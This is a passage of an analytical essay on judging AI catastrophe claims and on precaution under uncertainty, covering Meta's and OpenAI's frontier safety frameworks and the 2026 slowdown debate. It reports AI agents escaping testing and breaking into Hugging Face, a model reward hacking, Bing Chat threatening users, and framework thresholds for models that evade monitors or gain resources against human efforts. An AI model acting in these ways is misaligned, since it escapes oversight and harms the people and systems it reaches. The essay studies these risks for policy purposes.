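Mueller's proposal suits harms that already have a regulator. It is harder to apply to example B, the escape of AI agents. The Hugging Face intrusion came from an unreleased model inside one company and hit another company, so no regulator of medicine or copyright would have been involved. The agents needed no robots for the intrusion. They also had no way to keep themselves running for long, which supports Mueller's point about infrastructure. The evidence is mixed on his claim that programmers can fix what goes wrong. In the Anthropic experiment on reward hacking, ordinary safety training corrected the model's behaviour in conversation but not all of its behaviour in longer tasks.

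Swoboda and colleagues set out a formal version of the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. On this argument, it does so by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate public debate, letting companies steer that debate towards the future, and leading politicians to legislate for future systems. They find the evidence for these effects poor. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than warnings of extinction do. Executives signed a well-known statement on extinction risk, but so did many academics and others with no company to promote. More investment could also pay for work on present harms.

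In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the charge that existential risk distracts from present harms, using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which still concerned them more. This is good evidence about public opinion, but it can't show how legislators divide their time or foundations divide their money, where a real trade-off is most likely. For example, a parliamentary committee with one free month would have to choose between hearings on discrimination and hearings on escaped AI agents.

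The charge is therefore about particular budgets and timetables. Anyone making it should be able to name a measure that lost money or time, and anyone answering it should say what their own proposal would displace. The reply that society can do both is true in general but doesn't help that committee.

### Six tests

The following tests apply to any claim that AI threatens a catastrophe. They work best when the claim is paired with a proposed measure, because the symmetry tests show that a danger can justify a modest measure without justifying a drastic one.

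1. Harm: could people who disagree about AI agree on whether the harm had happened?
2. Evidence: has anyone observed a step of the path, or is every step imagined?
3. Refutation: which finding in the next few years would make the claim's supporters lower their estimate?
4. Direction: is there an equally plausible story in which the measure causes the harm, or in which the harm comes anyway?
5. Stakes: does the case still work if it counts only people alive today and uses the low end of the estimates?
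6. Displacement: what would the measure take money, time or freedom from?

The table applies them to the three examples. In example A, AI help with a biological attack, the measure is a filter that blocks requests for help making dangerous pathogens. In example B, it is monitoring of agents during a developer's internal tests, with the power to stop them. In example C, it is a rule that public offices regularly test whether staff still catch an AI model's errors.

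| Test | A: biological attack | B: escape of agents | C: gradual loss of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Pass | Pass for mass death | Pass if people can't meet basic needs, unclear if they only lose control |
| Evidence | Partial: past attacks, but no clear benefit from AI in the 2026 trial | Pass for early steps, fail for the last ones | Partial: some reliance on chatbots, little about institutions |
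| Refutation | Pass | Partial | Partial: not for permanence |
| Direction | Pass, with a cost to legitimate research | Pass | Pass |
| Stakes | Pass if AI adds even slightly to the risk | Pass if the low estimate isn't close to zero | Depends on how bad a comfortable life without control would be |
| Displacement | Some researchers' access | Developers' time and computing power | Staff time |

Example A does well because its harm is clear and researchers can repeat the laboratory trial with newer models. If several large trials found no benefit for novices or for people with some training, supporters of the filter should lower their estimate. The filter would also block some vaccine scientists, so it could in principle worsen a pandemic. That risk is real but easy to reduce, for instance by giving verified laboratories separate access.

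Example B passes the evidence test only in part, but it is still worth considering because the measure is a small burden compared with the harm and addresses the steps that people have already seen. The refutation test is harder. Supporters could agree to lower their estimate if, over several generations of more capable models, agents with good opportunities to leave their test environments almost never did so. They would have to define a good opportunity beforehand, or a sceptic could fairly accuse them of explaining away every year without an escape.

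Example C is weakest on the harm test, because more evidence about AI won't settle whether a comfortable life without control is a catastrophe. Supporters can avoid this problem by naming a narrower harm, such as a tax office that can no longer do its work without AI and can't tell when the AI is wrong. That harm is enough to justify testing the staff, though it isn't a catastrophe.

A worldwide halt to AI development would do much worse on the direction and displacement tests in all three examples. It would give up medical and economic benefits, and if some countries ignored it, the least careful developers might take the lead. These are reasons to demand stronger evidence for a halt than for monitoring. Opponents of a halt need strong evidence too. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is also a forecast about an unprecedented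 event and needs the kind of justification they ask of others.

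## Choosing what to do when the path is unknown

A minister who pays for a filter on dangerous biology questions knows which path she wants to block. To guard against paths nobody has described, she also needs a different kind of measure, and she has to decide how much to spend on it without a reliable probability. Choosing to do nothing could also lead to losses.

The filter is a path-specific safeguard, which blocks one identified path. A general safeguard, such as the ability to stop any AI system quickly, helps against many paths, including unidentified ones, but often does less against each. Philosophers and economists have proposed several rules for choosing between the two kinds of safeguard, and these rules can lead to different choices.

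### An example with three options

Suppose the minister can do nothing, fund a path-specific safeguard, or fund a general one. The losses below are invented and include the cost of any safeguard. The maximum loss is 100, for an unmitigated catastrophe.

| Option | No risk | Risk by a listed path | Risk by an unlisted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Path-specific safeguard | 2 | 20 | 100 |
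| General safeguard | 5 | 50 | 50 |

One rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss, which means multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the results. Let the chance of the listed risk be 5% and the chance of the unlisted risk be q. The expected losses are:

- do nothing: 100 × 0.05 + 100q = 5 + 100q
- path-specific: 2 × (0.95 − q) + 20 × 0.05 + 100q = 2.9 + 98q
- general: 5 × (0.95 − q) + 50 × 0.05 + 50q = 7.25 + 45q

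In this example, the path-specific safeguard is always better than doing nothing, and the general safeguard is the best choice when q exceeds 4.35 / 53, or about 8.2%. Two advisers who agree about everything except unlisted paths should therefore recommend different measures if one sets q at 2% and the other at 15%. An adviser who refuses to count any path until someone has identified it is in effect setting q to zero.

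The loss from the general safeguard matters just as much. If the loss in the world without risk were 2 instead of 5, the safeguard would be the best choice once q passed 3%. If the loss were 10, q would have to reach nearly 16%. People who disagree about unlisted paths can therefore often agree on general measures that lose little, but when the loss is large they have to argue about q, which nobody can measure.

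### Minimax regret

Minimax regret does not require probabilities. An option's regret is the difference between its loss and the smallest loss available in the same situation. For example, if the risk arises through the listed path, the best choice has a loss of 20 and the general safeguard has a loss of 50, so the safeguard's regret is 30.

| Option | No risk | Listed path | Unlisted path | Largest regret |
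|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| Path-specific safeguard | 2 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| General safeguard | 5 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Someone who follows the rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is the general safeguard. The rule is attractive when nobody can defend a value for q. But the answer would be the same whether the unlisted risk were one in two or one in a billion, and the minister would still have to buy the general safeguard if it cost 49 in a world without risk.

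The answer also depends on which options and situations the analyst includes. Suppose someone adds a halt to AI development, which loses 35 if there is no risk and 10 if there is a risk of either kind. The general safeguard's largest regret rises to 40, because the halt is a better option in both risky situations. The halt's largest regret is 35, so minimizing the largest regret now favors the halt. Yet if the listed risk is 5% and the unlisted risk 10%, the halt has an expected loss of about 31, compared with about 12 for the general safeguard. The halt would have the lower expected loss only if the two risks together exceeded about 43%.

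With the original three options, deleting the column for unlisted paths would make the path-specific safeguard the clear choice, with a largest regret of 2. Minimax regret therefore doesn't settle the dispute about unlisted paths, because people who disagreed about how probable those paths are would instead disagree about whether to include that column.

### The precautionary principle

In its weakest form, the precautionary principle holds that a serious possible harm can justify precautions before anyone proves it will happen. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions forbid every option, because each has some serious possible harm. Developing AI might destroy humanity, but stopping might leave people without a vaccine they will need or let a hostile state build the technology alone.

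The philosopher Stephen Gardiner avoids this problem by limiting when the principle applies. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he recommends choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, but only under four conditions, three of which he takes from John Rawls:

1. The people deciding have no reliable probabilities, or good reason to discount the ones they have.
2. They care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
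3. The other options have outcomes they could not accept.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Monitoring AI agents inside companies arguably meets all four conditions, since developers lose little by watching their own tests. A halt is harder to justify under the second condition, which requires decision-makers to care little about the gains they would give up. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) adds that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. People who share his expectations could not say they care little about such gains, so Gardiner's principle does not require them to support a halt.

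The fourth condition excludes bare possibilities, much as Hansson's symmetry tests do. It doesn't exclude every unlisted path, because people can have evidence that a kind of system causes harm in unexpected ways without knowing how it will do so next. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence of this sort for damage to computer networks, but much weaker evidence for mass death.

Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), answers Sunstein differently. Anyone applying the principle has to state how severe the harm is, how much evidence they require and which precaution follows. The precaution must be consistent, meaning the same version of the principle must not also count against it. It should also be efficient, meaning people should choose the less burdensome of two consistent precautions that work equally well.

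The rule "avoid anything with a conceivable path to catastrophe" fails Steel's consistency requirement because it forbids both building AI and halting it. A rule that requires at least one observed step on the path does better. It supports monitoring, which also passed Hansson's tests. Whether it supports a halt is less clear, because a halt in one country could let others catch up, and the start of that path has also been observed.

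Some campaigners want a much stronger rule. The AI Safety Newsletter reports that more than 50,000 people signed a 2025 call from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely, as well as strong public support. This reverses the usual burden of proof, since developers would have to show that superintelligence can be built safely before anyone had to show how it could cause harm. Supporters can argue that extinction is permanent, while a prohibition would only delay benefits such as new cures. That argument is strong if the delay is short, but weaker if scientists never reach a consensus.

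### How much of the path each measure needs

A filter requires the most detailed knowledge of the causal path, because its designers have to know which requests would help an attacker and which similar ones come from students or vaccine researchers. A capability threshold requires somewhat less, because a company only has to name a dangerous ability and test for it. *Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme where developers stop work when such a test finds a dangerous ability, and cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This scheme is more specific than a general moratorium, but it covers only the abilities that have been named in advance.

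Incident reporting, outside evaluation and security require only a rough idea of where trouble would appear. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) lists fifteen such measures and describes them as "risk-agnostic". For example, developers would register their largest models, let independent assessors examine them, document how to shut them down and report serious incidents. An inspector can use an incident report without having predicted the incident. When Casper and colleagues compared six countries and the European Union in February 2025, only the EU had enacted a duty to report incidents.

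These measures fail if the harm comes without warning or if nobody acts on the reports. Companies can also fill in forms without revealing much. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports compulsory risk reports but doubts that anyone knows how to specify one that a determined company couldn't easily game.

Resilience means preparing to limit damage and recover from it, whatever the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend it in *AI as Normal Technology* as the main response to uncertainty about AI. Their proposals include technical expertise inside government, protection for whistleblowers and better defences for the systems that attackers would target. They also warn that restricting AI to a few trusted companies could make society more fragile, because so much would depend on them.

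Resilience still requires a guess about how the path ends, because a stock of masks won't help restart a power grid. That guess is easier than guessing how the path starts, because there are fewer ways for a society to break down than ways for the breakdown to start. Like the measures Vermeer recommends, much of the spending on resilience would also be useful without AI. But nobody recovers from extinction, and preparing to recover does little against a permanent loss of control. Someone who thinks most of the danger comes from those outcomes should put less weight on resilience than Narayanan and Kapoor do.

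Slowing development requires the least knowledge of how AI would cause harm. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines "pacing the frontier" as controlling when developers within a jurisdiction build systems above a given capability level. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes a concrete version in which companies disclose how they use their computing power, auditors check the figures, and a cap limits the share spent on making models more capable. In their illustration, that share drops from 64% to 19%, and most of the freed computing power goes to serving customers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in ability driven by AI research on AI, by one year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments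 would have to use it to agree on something more lasting.

Deciding whether to slow down therefore requires a different kind of knowledge, about what people would do with the extra time, which benefits would be delayed and whether rivals would slow down too. A slowdown is also hard to evaluate afterwards. Researchers can count the dangerous requests that a filter missed, but if a year of slower progress passes without a catastrophe, they can't tell whether the slowdown prevented one.

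### Whether to wait for better evidence

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI models, and said that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from such models.

Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors made a more careful version of the argument that year in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They wrote that the risks used to justify "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. They asked researchers to classify risks and possible measures, study how much AI adds to each risk, and plan which measures to use in which circumstances.

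Casper and colleagues call these goals "unworkably vague" and say that researchers had arguably already met the first. They mainly object that waiting for evidence can stop it from appearing, because companies hold much of it and have reasons to keep it private. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers advise companies to be careful about putting dangers in writing, since an opponent could use the document in court.

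A short record without disasters can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

#### Tobacco and fossil fuels

Casper and colleagues compare today's demands for evidence with those made by industries that had something to hide. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should not act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science of global warming was too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues print both statements beside a passage from Lofgren's letter and ask readers to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to see the demand for scientific proof as "a formula for inaction and delay".

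The comparison shows that people can ask for more research as a delaying tactic, but not that everyone who asks is doing so. It also has weaknesses when applied to AI catastrophe. By 1965, large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General had officially said so the year before. The tobacco industry was denying evidence that existed, whereas evidence for the last steps of an AI catastrophe doesn't exist yet. Tobacco executives also denied that their product was dangerous, while several AI executives say publicly that theirs is.

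With both smoking and climate change, scientists could say roughly how the harm happened. Smoke damages the lungs, and carbon dioxide traps heat. These histories support acting on an identified path before scientists have proven every link, but they give little support for acting when no one has identified a path.

The warnings in those cases were also right. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder tumours in rats. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism in rats did not apply to people, and Congress dropped the requirement in 2000. Acting on the early evidence was a mistake, but a minor one, because Congress had chosen the milder measure.

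#### What the two sides still dispute

Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a similar distinction. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with AI, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

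The two sides therefore disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors asked for a high standard only before highly committal policies, and they too wanted model registration and incident reporting. They did not say what role regulators should play in either, while Casper and colleagues want the law to require both. The gap has since narrowed somewhat. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) count modelling and historical comparison as evidence alongside observed harm, and favour outside assessment and an incident-reporting system.

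Casper and colleagues also criticise five of the seventeen people who wrote the 2024 article for not disclosing ties to companies that regulation might affect, such as Meta. A note later added to the article says that several of them had unlisted affiliations, without naming any. The ties do not refute the article's argument.

Developers may fear that information they disclose will later justify stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is the purpose of evidence. Their answer is convincing about public safety but does less to address the losses of a company that has to reveal trade secrets. A register of models also doesn't prevent harm by itself, so it is worth the burden it imposes only if someone might make a different decision after reading it.

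### The 2026 calls to slow development

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people eventually signed. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

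The signers cite a path in which AI companies automate AI research, and capabilities then advance faster than people can understand or control the resulting systems. They name no final harm. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this was deliberate and wise, because it let people with different views of the danger sign. He also quotes Nate Soares's complaint that the phrase "emerging risks" could describe either agents that hack a company or machines that replace humanity.

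A vague path matters less when the request is this modest, as the earlier invented figures can show. Suppose the minister has bought the general safeguard, the listed risk is 5% and the unlisted risk is 10%. For a further cost of 1, she can buy tools that let her switch to the halt if a warning appears. If real dangers give a timely warning half the time, the tools save 0.15 × 0.5 × 40 = 3 on average. False warnings in 5% of the harmless cases cost 0.85 × 0.05 × 30, or about 1.3. The tools are therefore worth buying, with a net gain of about 0.7. If real dangers gave a timely warning only one time in five, a warning would be too weak to justify a halt and the money would be wasted. The option to slow down therefore depends on the monitoring and reporting that would supply the warnings.

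Other supporters named a harm. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators behind three state AI safety laws wrote that much of the country's digital infrastructure is at risk if researchers can't stop their models from going rogue. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a reason closer to resilience. He said that companies might have to slow down so that society has time "to harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

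#### Amodei's two paths

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei went further and called for a slowdown now. One of his two reasons is the stepping-stone path that the July signers cited, and its later steps are still missing.

Amodei's other path is much more specific. He imagines a group of agents with the same disregard for limits as those that attacked Hugging Face, but with greater abilities. He fears that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A sceptic can dispute each step, starting with the agents' persistence, since nobody has seen agents keep themselves running for months. Amodei gives no calculation for the six to twelve months, but because he names a time frame, people will be able to see by September 2027 whether AI agents have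 come close to that ability.

He also thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't have used the time well when the models they had were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is the right kind of argument for a slowdown because he explains what the extra time would achieve, though the size of the benefit is his own judgement.

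His plan would start by placing outside evaluators inside each company with employee-like access, the measure that depends least on either path. Democratic countries would then coordinate limits on the rate of progress and finally seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

#### What the opponents cited

Few of the best-known opponents disputed a step in Amodei's paths. *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, in The Indian Express, collects their responses. David Sacks, a frequent critic of Amodei, said that companies worried about superintelligence could agree not to build it, and that demanding regulation first would look like "blackmail". Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called the proposed coordination a cartel. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had said a few days earlier that AI companies stressed security problems because they planned to sell security products.

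These arguments are mostly about motive and don't address the paths Amodei describes. Gomez's objection does include its own path, in which safety rules let a few dominant companies set the terms for everyone else. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) shares part of this worry but agrees that the commercial race is dangerous. He questions whether the industry should police itself at all. His objection applies to coordination run by the companies, but not to a slowdown run by a government.

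The other path opponents cite ends with China in the lead. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI industry. Amodei himself gives the danger that authoritarian states will build AI first as a reason not to stop altogether.

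People who demand an identified path from those who fear AI should also demand one from those who say that slowing down would give China the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tries to trace one. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy. The analysis concludes that limits on computing power would remove a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it, and that holding back new releases might not reduce the lead at all. The figures are rough, and the analysis covers moderate measures. A halt lasting several years would give Chinese developers time to pass the Americans without copying anyone.

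#### The second essay

On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, including a "speed limit" on the use of AI to improve AI (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). The limit could be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams (*As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait (Parekh, *AI*, 2026).

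Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that, according to Amodei, no safety incident caused the delay. The company wanted to improve security and alignment first, and is moving more than 100 employees to that work. It thus accepted a delay without waiting for anyone to identify a complete causal path. The delay is limited, however. Smaller research projects continue, and six weeks is about a ninth of even the shorter period that Amodei said would greatly reduce the risk.

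Some opponents still want more than a slowdown. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responded by promoting the bill he wrote with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Amodei rejects a ban partly because he believes people can build AI safely, and he promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In his response to the second essay, thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this or how he would discover that he was wrong. Amodei has described a path to disaster in enough detail for others to dispute it, but he has still given few of the steps that would lead to safety.

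## Making an identified path a condition in company rules and law

A company that tests every new model needs a standing rule about which dangers to look for, because it can't argue about each one from scratch the way Amodei and his critics do. In 2025 Meta and OpenAI both wrote rules that require an identifiable causal path. A danger that doesn't meet this requirement may still get attention elsewhere in the company, but it has no threshold of its own that can stop a release.

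### From Meta's criteria to OpenAI's

Meta (2025) published its *Frontier AI Framework* that February. The company starts from outcomes it wants to prevent, then works back to the ways they could happen. It considers only risks that meet four criteria:

- Plausible: people can identify a causal pathway to the outcome, and can define at least one scenario along it that testers can simulate.
- Catastrophic: the harm would be large, devastating and possibly irreversible.
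- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome with existing tools, at that scale or cost or with that type of attacker.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to repair it.

Meta said its approach would keep it from spreading its efforts across "theoretical risks" that might not come from "the technology we are actually building". This company policy is close to the objection Ng made in 2015.

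In April 2025 OpenAI adopted much of the same wording and credited Meta in a footnote. Its five criteria require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. For a risk to be plausible, "it must be possible to identify a causal pathway for a severe harm". OpenAI dropped the simulated scenario and made measurement a separate criterion, so testers must have a way to measure abilities that closely track the potential for harm. It judges whether an outcome is "net new" by comparing it with what people could do using the tools of about 2021.

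That date keeps the baseline from moving with each release. Suppose each new model makes some attack 10% more likely to succeed than the previous one did. Each release looks like a small change, but after ten releases the attack is 2.6 times as likely to succeed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this "risk creep". Meta's 2025 wording set no date and did not exclude earlier AI models from the "existing tools". Its 2026 revision avoids this problem by using what people could do without general-purpose AI as the baseline.

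The Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes safety frameworks as especially valuable for risks with a "credible pathway to extreme harm". This wording does not exclude other risks, and the Forum adds that a risk can be credible even if it is unlikely. Meta and OpenAI also set no minimum probability, and none of the three says how detailed the path must be, so an outline that a biologist could dispute would probably be enough. The written criterion is therefore easier to meet than the proof that people often demand in public arguments.

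### The three examples under OpenAI's criteria

OpenAI has publicly categorized some risks but has not published a judgement on each criterion, so most entries below are inferences from its definitions.

| Criterion | A: biological attack | B: escape of agents | C: gradual loss of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Pass | Partial: early steps clearer than late ones | Pass |
| Measurable | Pass | Not in 2025 | Fail |
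| Severe | Pass | Pass for mass death | Pass only if people can't meet basic needs |
| Net new | Pass for novices | Pass | Probably pass |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Pass | Pass if nobody can stop the copies | Fail unless the loss is already beyond repair |
| Result | Tracked Category | Mostly a Research Category | Outside the framework |

Example A fits OpenAI's criteria because the company designed them with such risks in mind. Its testers check whether a model can supply sensitive information at each of five stages, from the first idea through acquiring and growing the material to releasing it. The risk stays in the framework despite the trial in which AI gave novices no clear benefit, because the criteria concern what a sufficiently capable model would make possible. Testing then determines whether a particular model has reached that level.

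In example B, the main obstacle is measurement. OpenAI put "autonomous replication and adaptation" among its Research Categories, which are for dangers that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously, or that matter mainly because they could weaken other safeguards. It also defined the category to exclude harm that depends on abilities it tracks elsewhere. An escaped agent that shut down hospitals by hacking them would therefore come under cybersecurity, which OpenAI tracks.

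The cybersecurity entry described part of the path to the Hugging Face intrusion fifteen months before it happened. OpenAI warned that a model able to bypass its test environment or its monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. It required safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of any model at the "high" level. Yet OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, as Constantin reports, it had underestimated what the model could do. Writing down the path did not help much because the safeguard depended on estimating the model's ability correctly.

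Example C meets the "plausible" criterion, which people argue about most, because its path is known, though diffuse. It fails on measurement because the harm depends on how thousands of institutions use many models, which no test of one model can track. The last criterion requires harm to be either sudden or irremediable, and this harm is too slow to count as sudden. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that the loss could become irremediable, but nobody can show in advance that people could never regain their influence. A company could therefore delete "plausible" from its rules and still exclude gradual disempowerment.

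The speed requirement has a sensible rationale. The Frontier Model Forum points out that sudden harms give people too little warning to react, so developers have to prepare before a release. A slow harm leaves time for other institutions to respond, but only if one of them is watching and can still act once the harm is visible. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the 2026 revision of its rules, states that gradual harms remain serious and that the company's other safety processes deal with them. Those processes cover Meta's own products, so they would not detect a slow loss of human influence across an economy.

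### What OpenAI removed and what it postponed

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories. Under that version, OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasive writing a borderline "medium" risk. In April 2025 it removed the category. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

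OpenAI gave two reasons. It said many of the problems need solutions across society, and pointed to its support for state laws on labelling where content comes from. It also said persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm.

The argument about severe harm follows from the definition. A covert campaign could change the result of an election without killing anyone or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It would not qualify even if investigators documented every step, so the removal of persuasion is not evidence that persuasion lacks a causal path. The argument about society is stronger, because a persuasive model's effect on public opinion depends on who spreads its messages and who sees them, and a laboratory test may predict that effect badly.

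Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told *Fortune* that downgrading deception was a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive. An investigator finds a campaign after it has begun, while a threshold could delay the model that makes it possible. OpenAI can investigate campaigns and also set a threshold, but since April 2025 this framework has required it to prepare before a release only for other dangers.

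Like Kulveit and colleagues, thezvi expects competition to cause gradual disempowerment even if developers solve alignment. He says so in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, which criticises a different OpenAI document. If he is right, example C could happen even if testers found nothing wrong with any model.

OpenAI's treatment of what it used to call "model autonomy" is harder to reconcile with its criteria. It split the category into three, making self-improvement a Tracked Category and long-range autonomy and autonomous replication Research Categories. Yet OpenAI describes the consequences of rapid self-improvement as "hard-to-predict". It can explain how AI research might advance faster than people can oversee it, but it does not specify how people would then come to harm. The later steps of autonomous replication have been described in at least as much detail. OpenAI seems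 to have treated self-improvement differently because it can measure how much a model speeds up research, so in this case measurability counted for more than a complete path.

OpenAI made nuclear weapons a Research Category for another reason. Governments know a great deal about how to build them, but much of that information is secret, and OpenAI says nobody can study the subject fully outside a classified setting. A path can therefore be well known to some people and still fail a company's criteria because the company's testers aren't allowed to see it.

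OpenAI still promises to develop threat models and tests for the dangers in its Research Categories, and to share summaries where it can. For autonomous replication, however, the only response it lists is to turn the category into a tracked one, and it sets no deadline. This is reasonable if the research advances faster than the models do, but in July 2026 the models were ahead of the research.

### The revisions of 2026

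In the April 2026 revision of its framework, Meta kept the requirement for a causal pathway and applied it to loss of control. The company looks for points that many paths to mass death have to pass through, instead of tracing each path to the end. It chose two such points, losing its ability to evaluate a model before deployment and losing its ability to monitor a model in operation. In the five-step escape example, Meta would need to identify the path only as far as the third step, where monitoring fails.

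Meta then assumes that a catastrophe would eventually follow, since it thinks an uncontrolled system is unlikely to always behave as intended. This is a weak basis for estimating a probability, because small failures could continue for decades without becoming a catastrophe. It is a better basis for a company rule, because a developer has good reasons to keep its monitoring working whether or not the last two steps are likely, and it doesn't need to know how they would happen.

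The revision also gives test scores that trigger closer scrutiny. One checkpoint is whether a model can consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more. Another is whether it can carry out a hidden second task without spoiling the first. The tests are precise, but nobody has shown how closely their results track the chance of a catastrophe. A model could therefore trigger none of the checkpoints and still be dangerous in some other way. Meta concedes that it cannot claim to have anticipated every scenario and that "unknown unknowns" are always possible.

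Meta also lists dangers that its tests are still too immature to cover, including a model copying itself out of the company and AI systems operating swarms of drones. Another is a gradual loss of oversight, in which people depend on AI for so long that they lose the skill to supervise it. Meta says this may happen throughout society, and it is a recognisable part of example C. For now, the entry commits the company to research, much like OpenAI's Research Categories.

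Meta also changed how much a model must add to the danger. In 2025 a model reached the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. If three companies sold models that could each guide the same attack, none would meet this standard, because the attacker could use either of the others. The 2026 standard is usually whether a model could "substantially contribute", which all three might do. At the same time, Meta replaced the instruction "stop" at the critical level with "develop with mitigations". This change is smaller than it sounds, because the older rule also let work resume once the company found adequate safeguards.

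#### OpenAI's governance framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that its own older set of rules, the Preparedness Framework, "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

The new document covers cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four risks that every signatory to the EU's code of practice must assess. OpenAI had removed persuasion about a year earlier under its own criteria, so the law seems to have brought back a danger that the company had excluded.

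The return is limited, since OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory, sets no levels for it, and still prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. But it does set three levels for loss of control. At the second, a model can do an expert's sustained work and reliably evade detection, even when monitors read its chain of thought. At the third, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and can gain resources while people actively try to stop it. OpenAI also calls these levels exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

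The document also says OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold, without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. The document presents this as an example of past caution and does not commit OpenAI to doing it every time. The practice reverses the burden of proof on whether the model has the dangerous ability, which is one link in the path. It does not address a danger that has no threshold because nobody has described the path to it.

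OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how a threshold works in practice. OpenAI held back some work in August, when it thought the model might have reached the critical level for cyberattack. By 1 September it had run more tests, and it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level and needed stronger safeguards. Because OpenAI had written down the dangerous ability in advance, it could act before anyone used the model to cause a catastrophe.

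#### The rewrite announced in August

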